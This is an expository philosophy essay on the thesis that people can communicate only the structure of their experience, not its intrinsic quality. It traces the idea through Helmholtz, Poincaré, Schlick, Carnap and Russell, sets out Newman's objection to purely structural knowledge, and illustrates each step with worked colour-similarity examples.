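# Structure and content in experience: the view that only relational structure can be communicated

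## Content, structure and the claim that only structure can be communicated

Some philosophers hold that people can communicate only the structure of their experience. On this view, a person can tell others how her experiences relate to one another, for example that red looks closer to orange than to green, but never what any one of them is like in itself. The best-known version comes from Moritz Schlick, who founded the Vienna Circle, a group of scientifically minded philosophers that met in the 1920s and 1930s. Rudolf Carnap and Bertrand Russell held related views, and scientists who study consciousness have recently taken up the idea again.

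Colour is the usual example. Suppose Ana and Ben pass every test of colour vision. They agree on whether any two paint chips match and on which two of any three are most alike. They use "red" and "green" for the same things. Ana asks Ben whether a ripe tomato looks the same to him as it does to her. He can reply that it looks much like a strawberry, a bit like an orange and nothing like a lettuce. But Ana knew he would say that, and she would have said the same. It is hard to think of anything he could add that would help answer her question.

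### Structure, isomorphism and symmetry

Ana is asking about phenomenal character, which is what it is like to have an experience, such as the look of red or the feel of an itch. Johannes Kleiner (2024), in *Towards a structural turn in consciousness science*, describes it as what it is like for an organism to live through a particular moment. Many philosophers think that an experience gets its phenomenal character from an intrinsic quality, one it has regardless of its relations to other experiences. Schlick called the felt quality "content", though philosophers also commonly use that word for what a thought is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moritz Schlick* gives the greenness of green and the smell of wood smoke as examples of content in Schlick's sense.

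A relation holds between two or more items, as when one tone is higher than another or one shade lies between two others. A structure is the pattern of relations among a set of items, considered apart from what the items are. For Kleiner, it consists of a set of points and the relations or functions that connect them, such as an ordering or a measure of distance. Experience has a lot of structure. Lee and Fink, in *Structuralism in the Science of Consciousness*, mention that colours vary in hue, saturation and brightness, that vision gets less precise from the centre of the visual field to its edge, and that pains come in different magnitudes.

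Very different materials can have the same structure. A written sentence is an arrangement of marks in space and a spoken one is a succession of sounds in time, yet anyone who can read can turn one into the other. Schlick inferred from this that the two sentences share a structure that is neither spatial nor temporal (*Erkenntnistheoretische Schriften 1926–1936*, which includes his 1932 lectures *Form and Content*).

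In an invented example, Ana rates how alike four colours look to her, from 0 (nothing in common) to 10 (the same).

| | red | yellow | green | blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | – | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| yellow | 4 | – | 4 | 1 |
| green | 1 | 4 | – | 4 |
| blue | 4 | 1 | 4 | – |

Exchanging the words "red" and "green" wherever they occur, while leaving every number in place, doesn't change the rating of any of the six pairs. Someone who had memorised the old ratings would therefore find nothing to correct. Red–green still has a 1, and yellow–blue is unaffected. Red–yellow and green–yellow swap ratings, but both were 4. Red–blue and green–blue also swap equal ratings.

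In mathematics, an isomorphism is a one-to-one matching of two sets that preserves all the relations under consideration. Ana's four colours are isomorphic to four chairs round a square table, if neighbouring chairs count as 4 and facing chairs as 1. A symmetry (or automorphism) is an isomorphism of a structure with itself, and it is non-trivial if it moves at least one item, as the red–green exchange does. Of the 24 ways to assign four words to four colours, eight preserve the numbers in Ana's table, corresponding to the eight ways of turning or flipping a square. One of the eight moves nothing, so the table has seven non-trivial symmetries.

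Suppose that tomatoes give Ben the experience that lettuces give Ana, and vice versa. Philosophers call this an inverted spectrum. If his experiences resemble one another to the same degree as hers, he will fill in the table with the same numbers.

This depends on the numbers. If we raise red–yellow to 5 and lower yellow–green to 3, the original assignment of words is the only one that preserves the table. A Ben with red and green exchanged would now rate tomato against lemon at 3 where Ana says 5, and the two of them would notice. So it matters a good deal whether people's actual similarity judgements have symmetries. Psychologists use these judgements to build much larger models known as quality spaces. But even a table with no symmetry would not fully answer Ana. It would rule out Ben having her four experiences in a different arrangement, but he could still have four other experiences,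 unlike any of hers, that stand in the same relations.

### What "communicate" means

In at least one legitimate sense, people can communicate experiences by causing them. If Ana wants Ben to know how her grandmother's soup tastes, she can make him the soup. If he is built as she is, he will have an experience like hers, which the communication thesis allows. Schlick called this communication by transportation and contrasted it with communication by expression. He imagined taking the greenness out of his own consciousness and putting it into someone else's, and remarked that the other person would then have the green itself but no expression of it.

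Ana might instead hold up a paint chip and say that this is the red she means. Ben then knows which paint she is talking about, which is often all that anyone needs. But the chip gives him his own experience, which may differ from hers. If his experiences of red and green were swapped relative to hers, he would still agree that the chip is red. Many descriptions that look purely verbal also work by pointing to a sample. "The colour of a ripe tomato", for example, relies on Ben's own memories of tomatoes.

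In the remaining sense, communication means conveying information, in words or other symbols, to someone who cannot rely on a sample or a memory. Schlick's test case is a person born blind. Others can tell such a person many truths about green, such as which objects have it and how one thing's colour differs from another's. Schlick thought nobody would even try to tell them what seeing green is like. In his view, having a word for the experience does not help, because a name on its own conveys nothing. He wrote that any means of communication conveys "structure, and nothing but structure."

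The communication thesis concerns only this last sense. It is about how much the message itself contributes, so its defender can grant that Ana often causes Ben to have experiences exactly like her own, and that a telephone call can be part of how she does it.

Reports have a second limit, which is easy to confuse with this one. Kleiner points out that a verbal report carries very little information compared with the experience. Someone who says that she saw red leaves out the shade and everything else in view. Kleiner thinks a structural description could get round this limit, much as a walker with a map can work out exactly where she is from the angles between three landmarks. A few bits of report, plus a good model of how experiences relate, might pin down what a person is experiencing in great detail. But if the communication thesis is right, some part of the experience would still be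 missing however detailed the description became. "Ineffable" can therefore mean either too rich for the words people actually use or impossible to convey in any system of symbols. The thesis involves the second, stronger sense.

### Three claims

People often confuse the communication thesis with two other claims. The first, the knowledge thesis, is that nobody can know more of another person's experience than its structure. The second is that structure is all there is. Applied to a single experience, this second claim becomes the individuation thesis, that an experience is the experience it is only through its relations to other experiences.

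Lee and Fink draw a similar distinction among current researchers. Methodological structuralists think that scientific methods give us knowledge only of the structural features of consciousness, while ontic structuralists think that there is nothing to consciousness except structure. The methodological view is a bit narrower than the knowledge thesis, since it concerns only scientific methods and leaves open whether there are other ways of knowing. In *Phenomenal Structuralism*, the philosopher David Chalmers uses the term "phenomenal structuralism" for views on which all truths about phenomenal character are structural, and he reads much of Carnap's *Aufbau* (1928) as such a view.

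The individuation thesis is the strongest of these claims, and the other two follow from it trivially. If an experience has nothing beyond its place in a structure, there is nothing more for Ana to express or for Ben to find out. The communication thesis also follows, or very nearly follows, from the knowledge thesis. If Ana could express more than structure, Ben would come to know more than structure, provided he understood her and had reason to believe her.

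The entailments don't hold in reverse. Even if the communication thesis is true, Ben may have grounds for thinking that tomatoes look to Ana as they look to him, because he and Ana have the same kind of eyes and much the same kind of brain, and similar causes tend to have similar effects. One can doubt that inference because he is generalising from only his own case, but the doubt has nothing to do with what words can communicate. To get from the communication thesis to the knowledge thesis, one has to add that a person can know another's experience only through what the other can express.

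The step to the individuation thesis needs even more. It seems consistent to say that Ana's experience of the tomato has an intrinsic quality, that Ben's has a different one, and that every sentence either of them utters conveys only relations. In that case the communication thesis would be true and the individuation thesis false, so if the case is consistent, the first thesis doesn't entail the second.

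Suppose Ana reads out the straight-line distances between four towns over the telephone. The listener can draw a map from them, but it may be a mirror image of the real layout, and he can't tell from the distances whether it is. It would be odd for him to conclude that the towns are not really one way round or the other. The best reply for a defender of the individuation thesis is that the missing fact was itself a relation. Once Ana adds that the third town lies to the left of the road from the first to the second, the listener can fix his map. Perhaps what seems to be left over in colour experience, once all the similarity ratings are in, is likewise just relations that nobody has listed yet. That could be right, but it needs an argument about colour experience, which the communication thesis doesn't provide.

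Schlick accepted the communication thesis but still spoke of content. He thought that content fills the structure and that nobody can ever say what it is. Even so, he would have objected to the story about Ana and Ben, because he held it meaningless to assert that content is the same in two minds. Someone who accepts the communication thesis would reach the individuation thesis by adding, roughly, the principle that a difference nobody could ever express is no difference at all. Many philosophers reject that principle, and much of the later dispute depends on whether it is true.

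### Helmholtz and Poincaré

The idea is older than Schlick. Hermann von Helmholtz, a physicist and physiologist, argued in *The Facts in Perception*, an address he gave in Berlin in 1878, that a sensation is a sign of its external cause and not an image of it. An image has to resemble its object in some respect, as a statue does in form, but a sign only has to be the same whenever the same object acts in the same circumstances. Helmholtz thought we can learn a great deal from such signs, because regularities in the world produce regularities among them. If a certain berry forms red pigment and sugar together as it ripens, people will find that the red look and the sweet taste go together, even if neither sensation resembles anything in the berry. He also noticed that sensations can be compared for likeness only within a single sense. Yellow is more like orange than like blue, but it makes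 no sense to ask whether sweet is more like blue or like red.

Helmholtz was concerned with how sensations relate to things outside the body. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré, in *The Value of Science* (1905), applied much the same thought to the relation between one mind and another. Suppose, he wrote, that a cherry and a poppy give him one sensation and a leaf gives him a second, and that for his neighbour it is the other way round. Both have learned to call the cherry red, so neither will discover the difference. He can discover that his neighbour, like him, gets the same sensation from the cherry as from the poppy. Poincaré held that nothing is objective unless people can communicate it in speech, and he concluded that only the relations between sensations are objective. He considered the objection that people's shared response to beauty shows that their sensations are alike in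 quality. He answered that the response might attach to different sensations in different people, or might depend on how the sensations fit together.

The only relation Poincaré uses in the cherry example is sameness, which makes his case easier to make. If two people can compare only whether things look the same or different, all 24 ways of assigning the four colour words fit equally well. Graded ratings cut the number to eight in the table above, and slightly uneven ratings cut it to one. Of the three claims, Poincaré accepted the communication thesis and the knowledge thesis. His example seems to presuppose that the individuation thesis is false, since he describes two sensations that could swap places without changing any relation.

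Schlick knew the work of both writers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry traces a line from Helmholtz's theory of signs to Max Planck, who supervised Schlick's doctorate in physics, and then to Schlick. In 1921 Schlick helped bring out a centenary edition of Helmholtz's writings on knowledge. In a note to the passage about signs, he wrote that the essence of all knowledge is to form an image of what is lawful in the world by means of a system of signs, and that knowledge needs no other method.

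## Schlick and Carnap on form and content

Schlick came to the communication thesis gradually. In *General Theory of Knowledge* (1918, revised 1925), he held that to know a thing is to recognise it as something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry retells his example of a man who sees a shape in the distance and recognises it as an animal, then as a dog, and finally as his own dog Fritz. Physicists similarly recognised light as a wave and, later, as an electromagnetic wave. Knowing therefore takes two terms, the thing and what it is recognised as, while having an experience takes only one. In Schlick's view, someone absorbed in the blue of the sky enjoys the blue but knows nothing about it until he recognises it as the colour that people call "blue".

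Schlick also thought that mental images were too blurred for science. To get exact concepts, he borrowed a method from the mathematician David Hilbert, whose axioms for geometry define points and lines only by how they relate to one another, so anything that satisfies the axioms will do. Schlick saw that a definition of this kind could never make clear to someone born blind what yellow is, because other things could always satisfy it. But he did not yet call anything incommunicable. He took it for granted that other people looking at a cloudless sky experience much the same blue as he does, and that each listener in a concert hall has their own, similar copy of each tone. He admitted that nobody could strictly prove this, but he saw no need to argue about it.

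Schlick changed his mind in a 1926 essay on experience, knowledge and metaphysics. He now wrote that nobody can even conceive of a method for comparing one person's red with another's, and he inferred that the question whether they are the same has no meaning that anyone could state. According to Johannes Friedl and Heiner Rutte, who edited Schlick's writings from this period, this essay was the first in which he linked the contrast between experiencing and knowing to the contrast between what people can and cannot say. He had valued Hilbert's method because it made concepts exact, and now he valued it because it let people with private experiences share knowledge. His argument against metaphysics was that metaphysicians want to know the inner nature of things by a kind of intuition, which is only a way of having something, not of knowing it.

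### The argument of the London lectures

In November 1932 Schlick gave three lectures at the University of London under the title *Form and Content*. He began by asking how we can understand sentences we have never seen before. A schoolboy who opens Xenophon's *Anabasis* learns from its first sentence that Darius had two sons. Nobody can have taught him that the sentence stands for that fact, because both are new to him. But we have to be taught what a name stands for. If we know which sound the letter M stands for and someone turns it upside down, we have to ask what the new letter stands for, whereas anyone who understands "the ring is lying on the book" also understands "the book is lying on the ring". Schlick called what a name does "representation" and what a sentence does "expression". He thought that bees and ants, with their fixed stock of signals, have only representation.

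Expression is possible because the same signs can be arranged in different ways, whatever they are made of. Schlick pointed out that he could express all the plays of Shakespeare by moving a chair about his room, once people had agreed which position stood for which letter. A score and a gramophone record can express the same song, though they look nothing alike. Schlick thought a sentence must share something with the fact it expresses, and since this could not be the material, he concluded it was the structure.

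He then asked what happens when someone describes the colour of a green leaf on his desk. One can say that it is bluer than the blotting paper, or darker than some green thing one saw yesterday. Each statement compares the leaf with something else and helps to fix its colour's place among the other colours. Schlick called the leaf's match or mismatch with the blotting paper an external relation, because the paper might have been dyed differently. The relations between this particular green and the other shades are internal, because a colour with a different place in the order of colours would not be this green. On his account, sentences state external relations, while internal relations show themselves in which sentences about green make sense. Replacing "green" with "triangular" in the descriptions of the leaf, for example, produces nonsense.

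Schlick called whatever has this structure "content". He argued that nobody can express it, because an expression is a kind of picture, and a picture has to differ from its original. A picture that repeated everything about the original would just be a second original. Content is what the original has and its pictures lack. Schlick admitted that this makes his thesis a tautology, and he denied that he had discovered anything. The tautology establishes less than he seems to want, because defining content as whatever no picture can share does not show that the look of green is content. For that he relied on the example of a person born blind, to whom we would not even try to describe green. Many people would agree with him about green, but his claim about it does not follow from the definition.

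Schlick argued that even a colour sample does not communicate the content of an experience. He imagined that a disease had wiped out his memory of green, and that he had earlier painted a patch in his notebook to match the leaf. No words in the notebook could bring the colour back, but the patch seemingly could. He replied that a reader always has some content in front of him, even if it is only the look of the ink, so the patch helps only if it conveys the content of the earlier experience. For that, the green Schlick sees now must be the same as the green he saw then. The patch cannot guarantee this, because it may have changed and it looks different under different conditions. To say that the two greens are the same is to make a further statement, and in his view sameness and similarity are themselves structural. The patch is therefore one more sign in the language, like the pictures in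 hieroglyphic writing.

Schlick thought that people understand one another because each hearer fills the structure with his own content, as a child colours in an outline drawing. A blind person can learn the order of the colours from a solid model in which neighbouring points stand for similar shades, and can follow statements about colour by filling them with content from touch. Structure can be communicated even to a being with unknown senses. To tell it the number ten, Schlick could give it some stimulus ten times. If every stimulus caused two impressions in the being, it would still not take him to mean twenty, or not for long, because its impressions would always come in pairs and it would learn to count by pairs.

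While revising the first lecture in 1933 and 1934, Schlick took this idea to its limit. Suppose that the content one man has when he looks is like the content another has when he listens, but that their perceptions have the same order and structure. Both would say that they see with their eyes, use the same names, and agree about which things are alike, and every test would give the same result for both. If the second man could get inside the first one's head, he would be astonished to find that he now heard with his eyes and saw with his ears. But he can't, so the two would understand each other perfectly even though the content of their experience was entirely different. Schlick concluded that meaning and understanding have nothing to do with content.

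The example assumes that sounds can stand in the same relations as colours, which actual sounds may not. Schlick himself thought the supposition was meaningless, and said he was borrowing the metaphysician's incorrect language to state it. He was applying the Vienna Circle's criterion of meaning, on which to understand a statement is to know what would show it to be true or false. No test could show that two people's contents are the same, or that they are different, so by this criterion neither statement means anything. The American philosopher C. I. Lewis had called the question "idle speculation" because nobody can investigate it, though he thought it kept some meaning, since love and sympathy are concerned with what other people's experience is really like. Schlick found "idle" much too weak, and replied that a poem can produce grief in a reader but cannot communicate what grief is like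 any better than a physics book can.

### Carnap's railway map

Carnap had reached a similar position in the *Aufbau* (1928) by thinking about science. He asked whether one can identify a particular object by structure alone, without pointing to it or naming it. His example is a map of the Eurasian railway network that shows correctly how the lines connect the stations but omits the names and distorts the distances. To work out which dot is which, a reader can't rely on the shapes of the lines, but she can look for the junctions where the most lines meet. Suppose there are twenty, with eight lines each. She counts the stations along each line to the next junction and compares her counts with the real network. Two junctions are very unlikely to agree in all eight numbers, so she can identify all twenty and work outwards from there. If two stations still come out alike, she can bring in roads,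 telephone lines and eventually every relation in science. Carnap held that if they are alike even then, they are the same as far as science is concerned, even if somebody feels them to be different.

This method fails on Ana's original table of colour ratings. Every colour has one rating of 1 and two of 4, so a description of any one fits all four. The method works if we raise the red–yellow rating to 5 and lower the yellow–green rating to 3. Red then has the ratings 1, 4 and 5, yellow has 1, 3 and 5, green has 1, 3 and 4, and blue has 1, 4 and 4. Someone who knew which ratings each colour has could put the headings back on a table that had lost them.

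In a passage that Schlick's editors quote, Carnap wrote that every scientific statement can in principle be turned into a statement purely about structure. He thought that science must do this because it aims to be objective, and whatever one can only point to is in the end subjective. His reasoning was that no two people have the same stream of experience. If "red" got its meaning from what each speaker experiences when looking at a tomato, it might mean something different for each of them, whereas a position in a network of relations can be the same for everyone. Pure structure may not be enough, however, because to say only that some relation with a given pattern exists is to say almost nothing (Newman's problem). Carnap tried to avoid this problem by limiting himself to what he called "founded" relations.

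Carnap regarded a purely structural statement as complete, while Schlick thought it was an empty frame that each person has to fill from experience. Carnap's claim was mostly about science, but Schlick's also covered ordinary conversation and poetry. The most important difference for what followed is that only Schlick insisted there is something nobody can say.

### Saying the unsayable

Schlick told his audience that nobody can say anything about content. If the word "content" in his sentence "Content cannot be expressed" stands for content, the sentence says something about content and is a counterexample to itself. If the word stands for something else, the sentence isn't about content.

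Schlick saw the problem. He confessed to being "guilty of a misuse of language" and said that most of the sentences in his lecture were not propositions. He was using them to produce true thoughts in his listeners, not to communicate any. Wittgenstein had said something similar at the end of his *Tractatus* (1921), where he wrote that anyone who understands him will come to see his sentences as nonsense. This defence is unsatisfying. If a listener ends up with the true thought that nobody can express content, she can presumably put it into those very words, and then they do express something. The defence also seems to conflict with Schlick's claim that his thesis is a tautology, since the words in a tautology must mean something.

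Other members of the Circle were impatient with this. Friedl and Rutte report that Carnap wrote in 1932 that the concept "unsayable" is empty and that one can speak about everything. The sociologist Otto Neurath had remarked that anyone who wants to avoid metaphysics should indeed be silent, but not "about something".

Carnap gave his full verdict in *Philosophy and Syntax*, the last part of *The Logical Syntax of Language* (1934). He thought many philosophical sentences seem to be about things but are really about words. He proposed that a philosophical sentence is fit for discussion only if it can be translated into one that is openly about words. Under the label "a mythology of the inexpressible" he listed warning examples from the Circle and its allies, without naming their authors. One was the claim that experience has, besides its structure, "an unutterable content which is nevertheless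 very well known to us". Friedl and Rutte think several of the examples unmistakably point to Schlick.

Carnap then took "there are unutterable objects" to mean that some objects have no names, which he translated as "there are names of objects that are not names of objects". "The unutterable experience blue" became, in effect, "the experience-word 'blue' is not an experience-word". Both results are contradictions. Carnap added that the authors probably did not intend this.

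The claim that some things cannot be named is probably not self-contradictory. Many grains of sand have no name, and saying so is not the same as saying that some names are not names. Carnap could derive a contradiction only by assuming that talk about things always comes down to talk about their names. Schlick had allowed in 1932 that we can name a content such as blue, and had said only that the name communicates nothing. Carnap's translation therefore applies only to the claim that nobody can name the experience, not to the claim that naming it doesn't convey what it is like. Schlick did invite the criticism, though, by going further in the revised lecture and writing that content "cannot be mentioned".

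He didn't need to go that far. A witness may say that a man walked past and that she can't describe his face. She has mentioned the face and told us something about it, but not what it looked like. Similarly, we can say that Ana's experience has a certain quality when she looks at a lettuce, and that no words convey what that quality is. This is the communication thesis, and it doesn't contradict itself. But it creates a serious problem for Schlick, because if we can mention Ana's quality and Ben's, it seems that we can also ask whether they are the same.

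Schlick's last papers go some way in this direction. He never published the lectures, and in January 1935 he wrote to the French philosopher Louis Rougier that the whole plan of the book no longer matched his views. In London he had insisted that awareness is not knowledge, but from 1934 he treated a person's awareness of her current experience as a kind of knowledge, immediate and immune to error. In 1935 he described imaginary worlds in which inner qualities have no regular connection with behaviour, and accepted that a person might have a language for himself alone. In the same paper and in *Meaning and Verification* (1936) he described conceivable circumstances in which one person would have access to the content of another's experience. Friedrich Waismann, his close associate in the Circle, commented that the distinction between the communicable and the incommunicable had thereby lost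 its original sense. But as Friedl and Rutte note, Schlick never openly withdrew the doctrine, and in 1936 he still held that objective statements about the external world give only its structure.

### Without the criterion of meaning

Few philosophers now accept the criterion of meaning in Schlick's form. Friedl and Rutte think he was probably the only member of the Circle to keep the strict version to the end, whereas Wittgenstein was already calling the criterion just a "rule of thumb" in 1932–33. Friedl and Rutte also consider the criterion decisive for the plausibility of Schlick's argument, which raises the question of how much of the argument works without it.

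The difference between naming and expressing doesn't depend on the criterion, and it seems right, but it shows less than Schlick wanted. A reader learns something new from the arrangement of the words in "the ring is lying on the book", but he also has to know what rings and books are, and no arrangement of unfamiliar words will teach him that. The idea that a sentence shares a structure with its fact is more doubtful. Wittgenstein, whose *Tractatus* had inspired it, later called it a mistake. The communication thesis doesn't need that idea, but it does require that explanations of words end in samples that each person has to encounter for himself.

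The loss of the criterion matters here. If it is meaningful to say that the green in the notebook is the same as the green of the leaf, then it may also be true, and in that case the patch has communicated the content. The same goes for two people with similar eyes and brains who look at one sample. Schlick's argument still shows that we cannot tell from the sample whether the content was communicated, but it no longer shows that there is no such thing as communicating it.

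The story about the man who hears with his eyes is stronger for someone who rejects the criterion. Schlick thought the supposition meaningless, so he could not strictly use it as a premise, but someone who rejects the criterion can take it at face value. If two people could have different contents and the same structure, they would exchange exactly the same sentences, and no hearer could work out from the sentences which content the speaker had. This is good support for the communication thesis, but not for Schlick's further conclusion that a word like "green" never stands for content. The word might stand for whatever quality each speaker has when he looks at leaves, much as "my mother" stands for a different woman depending on who says it. Ruling this out would require holding that a word's meaning includes only what speakers can check with one another, which is the criterion again or something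 very close to it.

The claim that it makes no sense to ask whether Ana's experience is like Ben's does not survive. Without it, content looks like a real feature of the world that every statement of science leaves out. Livingston (2004), in *Husserl and Schlick on the Logical Form of Experience*, argues that this opposition between structural explanation and the content of experience outlasted the Circle's projects and led to the present-day problem of explaining consciousness. Schlick warned his audience against imagining two realms, one of form that we can know and one of content that is closed to us. But the criterion of meaning was his main reason for denying the second realm, and it is hard to see what else in the lectures could take its place.

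## Russell on structural knowledge, and Newman's objection

Bertrand Russell accepted something like the two realms that Schlick warned against, but for him the quality we do not know belongs to the world outside us. He thought that physics tells us only about the structure of that world, whereas each of us knows the quality of his own experience directly. The mathematician Max Newman replied that someone who knows only the structure of something knows almost nothing about it. He was objecting to Russell's account of physics, but his objection also threatens the claim that people can communicate only structure.

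### Why physics yields only structure

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Russell asked how much we can know about events that nobody perceives. All the evidence for physics comes from what he called percepts, such as the patches of colour and noises people notice. To get from these to their causes, he assumed that when two percepts differ, their causes differ too. If Ana hears several notes of different pitch, different physical events have reached her ear. Her notes form a series from low to high, so Russell inferred that the events also form a series, ordered by some feature that varies with pitch. She can't infer what that feature is like in itself. Similarly, a physicist may use the difference between blue and red, but not "the blueness of blue".

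The inference also loses detail, because different causes can produce percepts that nobody can tell apart. A man half a mile away looks the same whether or not he is frowning, and one of two glasses of water that look alike may cause typhoid. So the causes have at least as much structure as the percepts, and probably a good deal more. Russell concluded that we should be completely agnostic about everything in the physical world except its mathematical properties. In *Introduction to Mathematical Philosophy* (1919), he had compared our knowledge of nature to a statement in a language whose grammar and syntax we know but whose vocabulary we don't.

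Percepts are the exception. Russell wrote that we know their quality but know their laws less well than we would like, while in physics we know only the laws. He did not infer that physical events are very unlike experiences, because if we know nothing of the events' quality, we can't know that it differs from the quality of percepts, and percepts are themselves part of the physical world. Some later philosophers have built on this to argue that consciousness is the intrinsic nature of matter.

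### Russell and Schlick on telling others

In the 1919 book Russell discussed the view that unknowable things lie behind appearances, and that differences among the things match the differences among the appearances. If that were so, he argued, the world of things and the world of appearances would have the same structure, and any proposition with "a communicable significance" would be true of both or of neither. They could differ only in "that essence of individuality which always eludes words and baffles description", which he considered irrelevant to science.

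The same reasoning applies to two minds. If Ana's colour experiences and Ben's have the same structure, anything communicable that is true of hers is also true of his. Russell came close to drawing this conclusion in 1927. He wrote that if one person sees red where another sees green, and vice versa, the fact is "undiscoverable and harmless". But if someone sees one colour where others see two, we can find that out.

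Russell and Schlick therefore roughly agree about what people can tell one another, but they disagree about whether the rest is knowledge. Ana can't tell Ben what a lettuce looks like to her. Schlick thinks Ben misses no knowledge as a result, because merely seeing green isn't knowledge. Russell thinks he does, because Ana's direct acquaintance with the green is knowledge that she can't put into words.

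Russell's view seems closer to what most people would say about a person born blind, who appears to lack knowledge and not just enjoyment. It also doesn't need the criterion of meaning, since Russell assumed there is a fact about whether Ana's red is Ben's green, even if nobody can discover it. But he has to accept knowledge that its owner can't express, which Carnap would surely have put in his mythology of the inexpressible.

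### Newman's objection

According to Grattan-Guinness (2012), in *Logic, Topology and Physics*, Newman had heard Russell give some of the book's chapters as lectures in Cambridge in 1926 and had helped him prepare two others. Newman found Russell's division of knowledge attractive, and compared what it lets us know of the physical world to what someone could tell a blind man about a picture. But he did not think the division was tenable as Russell had stated it.

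In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), Newman considered what we could claim about the physical world if we knew only its structure. We could not say which relation holds between physical events, because knowing that would be knowing something besides structure. We could claim only that some relation or other holds among the events in a certain pattern. Newman objected that any collection of things with the right number of members can be organised into that pattern.

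Newman's own illustration of a structure can be used to explain the proof. Suppose that among four people, A and B know each other, as do B and C, C and D, and D and A, while the other two pairs are strangers. If we draw a dot for each person and a line for each acquaintance, we get a ring. Now take any four things, say a spoon, the Moon, a bus ticket and Napoleon, and match them in that order with A, B, C and D. Let R be the relation that holds between the spoon and the Moon, the Moon and the ticket, the ticket and Napoleon, and Napoleon and the spoon, and between no other pair. Two of the things stand in R exactly when the matching people know each other, so the things have the same structure as the people.

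This construction used no facts about spoons or the Moon, and it works for every other four-place pattern. We list the pairs of places that the pattern connects and put our four things in those places. This is legitimate because in Russell's logic a relation need be no more than a set of pairs. Four things make 16 ordered pairs, including each thing paired with itself, and any selection of those pairs is a relation. So any four things have 2¹⁶, or 65,536, two-place relations among them.

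In general, for any collection D and any structure W:

*There is a relation on D with the structure W if and only if D has as many members as W has places.*

If some relation on D has the structure W, an isomorphism matches the members of D one-to-one with the places in W, so D has as many members as W has places. Conversely, if D has as many members as W has places, there is a one-to-one matching f from the places to the members. We can then define R to hold between f(i) and f(j) exactly when W connects place i to place j, which gives R the structure W. The same argument covers relations among three or more things, several relations at once, and infinite collections. So someone who says only that some relation on the physical world has the structure W has told us only how many things the world contains.

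Newman's objection doesn't apply to claims about a particular relation. For example, it is an ordinary factual claim that four people, A, B, C and D, form a ring *with respect to acquaintance*, and it would be false if A and C had met.

### Which relations count

A natural reply is that R in the example isn't a real relation, because the spoon and the Moon have nothing to do with each other and we merely listed them together. Newman considered restricting the claim to real relations, but thought this couldn't be done. He called a relation fictitious if its only property is that it holds between the things it holds between. Suppose we already know one structure that four events have, and we use it to name them a, α, β and γ. Then the relation "has a name from a different alphabet" connects a to each of the other three. It isn't fictitious in his sense, and it gives the events a new pattern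 with a at the centre. We could get any other pattern the same way.

Newman admitted that such relations are trivial, but he argued that we cannot exclude them by counting only important relations. If we know nothing about the relations except which things they connect, we cannot tell which ones are important. We would have to treat importance as one of the basic, unanalysable features of the world, which he thought absurd.

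The alphabet example is weaker than the main proof. It relies on names that people assigned, and it seems fair to exclude relations that depend on our labels. But excluding them requires knowing what a relation is, beyond which things it connects, and on the strict view we never know that.

Russell conceded the point at once. *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy* (Landini 2017) discusses his letter of 24 April 1928, in which he admitted that his statements about knowing only structure were "either false or trivial" and said he was "somewhat ashamed" not to have noticed. *Neurophenomenal structuralism* (Lyre 2022) quotes the rest of the letter, where Russell explained that he had never really meant to say that we know only structure. He had always assumed that percepts could be "co-punctual" with events that nobody perceives (roughly, overlap with them in space and time). He thought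 this relation could also hold between percepts and that we can perceive it. On this view, we know the nature of at least one relation, and physics gives us the structure of the world with respect to it.

Newman had already proposed much the same repair at the end of his article and had pointed out problems with it. We learn from our percepts what it is for events to be near each other, and we then have to extend the notion to the inside of atoms. Once we allow that we know one thing about the physical world that isn't structural, we can fairly ask why we couldn't know others. Newman sent Russell two more long letters that year, but Grattan-Guinness reports that Russell didn't answer them.

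Landini doubts that Russell conceded as much as he seems to. He thinks Russell took Newman's point to be about orderings in which every group of items has a first member. The number of items settles the structure of such an ordering if the number is finite, but not if it is infinite. Russell's construction of space-time points assumed infinitely many events, so on this reading he had avoided the problem, and Landini suspects that a "not" is missing from the letter. Landini may be right about what Russell had in mind, but this doesn't answer the objection as Newman stated it, because Newman's proof also works for infinite collections.

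Carnap ran into the same difficulty on his own. In the *Aufbau* he built the concepts of science from a single relation between a person's momentary experiences, remembering one as similar to another. To make the system purely structural, he wanted to remove even the name of that relation and say only that there is a relation with a certain pattern. He saw that if we shuffle the experiences, we get a different relation with the same pattern. He therefore admitted only "founded" relations, those that correspond to something natural that a person can experience, and suggested counting "founded" as a basic concept of logic.

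It is hard to see how naturalness could be a logical notion, because logic applies to every subject matter alike, whereas whether a relation is natural or possible to experience depends on the relation. Chalmers accepts Carnap's solution, but he infers from Newman's problem that any such system "needs something extra-logical in the base". Kleiner, in *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science*, reports this and adds two worries that other philosophers have raised. Scientists may revise their view of which relations are natural, and we may need non-structural language to separate the natural relations from the others.

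### The communication thesis after Newman

Suppose that Ana follows Schlick and tries to convey only structure. She reads her table of ratings to Ben, but she replaces the colour words with numbers and doesn't tell him what the ratings measure. He learns that she has four experiences and that some relation holds between the first and third to degree 1, between the first and second to degree 4, and so on. This is true of any four experiences, even a toothache, an itch, the smell of coffee and the sound of a bell, because we can define a graded relation among them with exactly those values, however uneven they are. Even if Ana conveyed a full model of human colour experience this way, with thousands of shades, Ben would learn only how many experiences it covers.

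If Ana adds that the ratings measure how alike the experiences are, Ben learns that the first and the third have almost nothing in common. This could have been false, since every rating would have been close to 10 if the experiences had been of four shades of pink. Similarly, a reader of Carnap's railway map can work out which dot is which station only because she knows that the lines stand for railway tracks. If the lines could stand for any relation, any dot could be any station.

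So the communication thesis is false if "structure" means pure structure. The obvious repair is Russell's, on which Ana and Ben share an understanding of at least one relation, likeness, and she tells him the pattern her experiences form under that relation. But Newman's question about this repair applies here too. If they can both understand "alike", whose meaning isn't purely structural, why can't they both understand "red"?

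It doesn't help Schlick much to say that Ben fills in the relation from his own experience, as he fills in the colours. If Ben may fill it in with any relation he likes, he has learnt only a number. If there is one relation he has to use in order to understand her, the two of them share something besides structure.

A better answer starts from how people learn the words "alike" and "red". Someone born blind can learn "alike" from tones and textures and then apply it to colours when others describe them to him, but he can't learn "red" that way. On this view, words can tell a person about experiences he has never had, but only through relations he already knows from experiences he has had. This is weaker than what Schlick claimed, but it keeps the main point, that the intrinsic quality of experiences can't be communicated.

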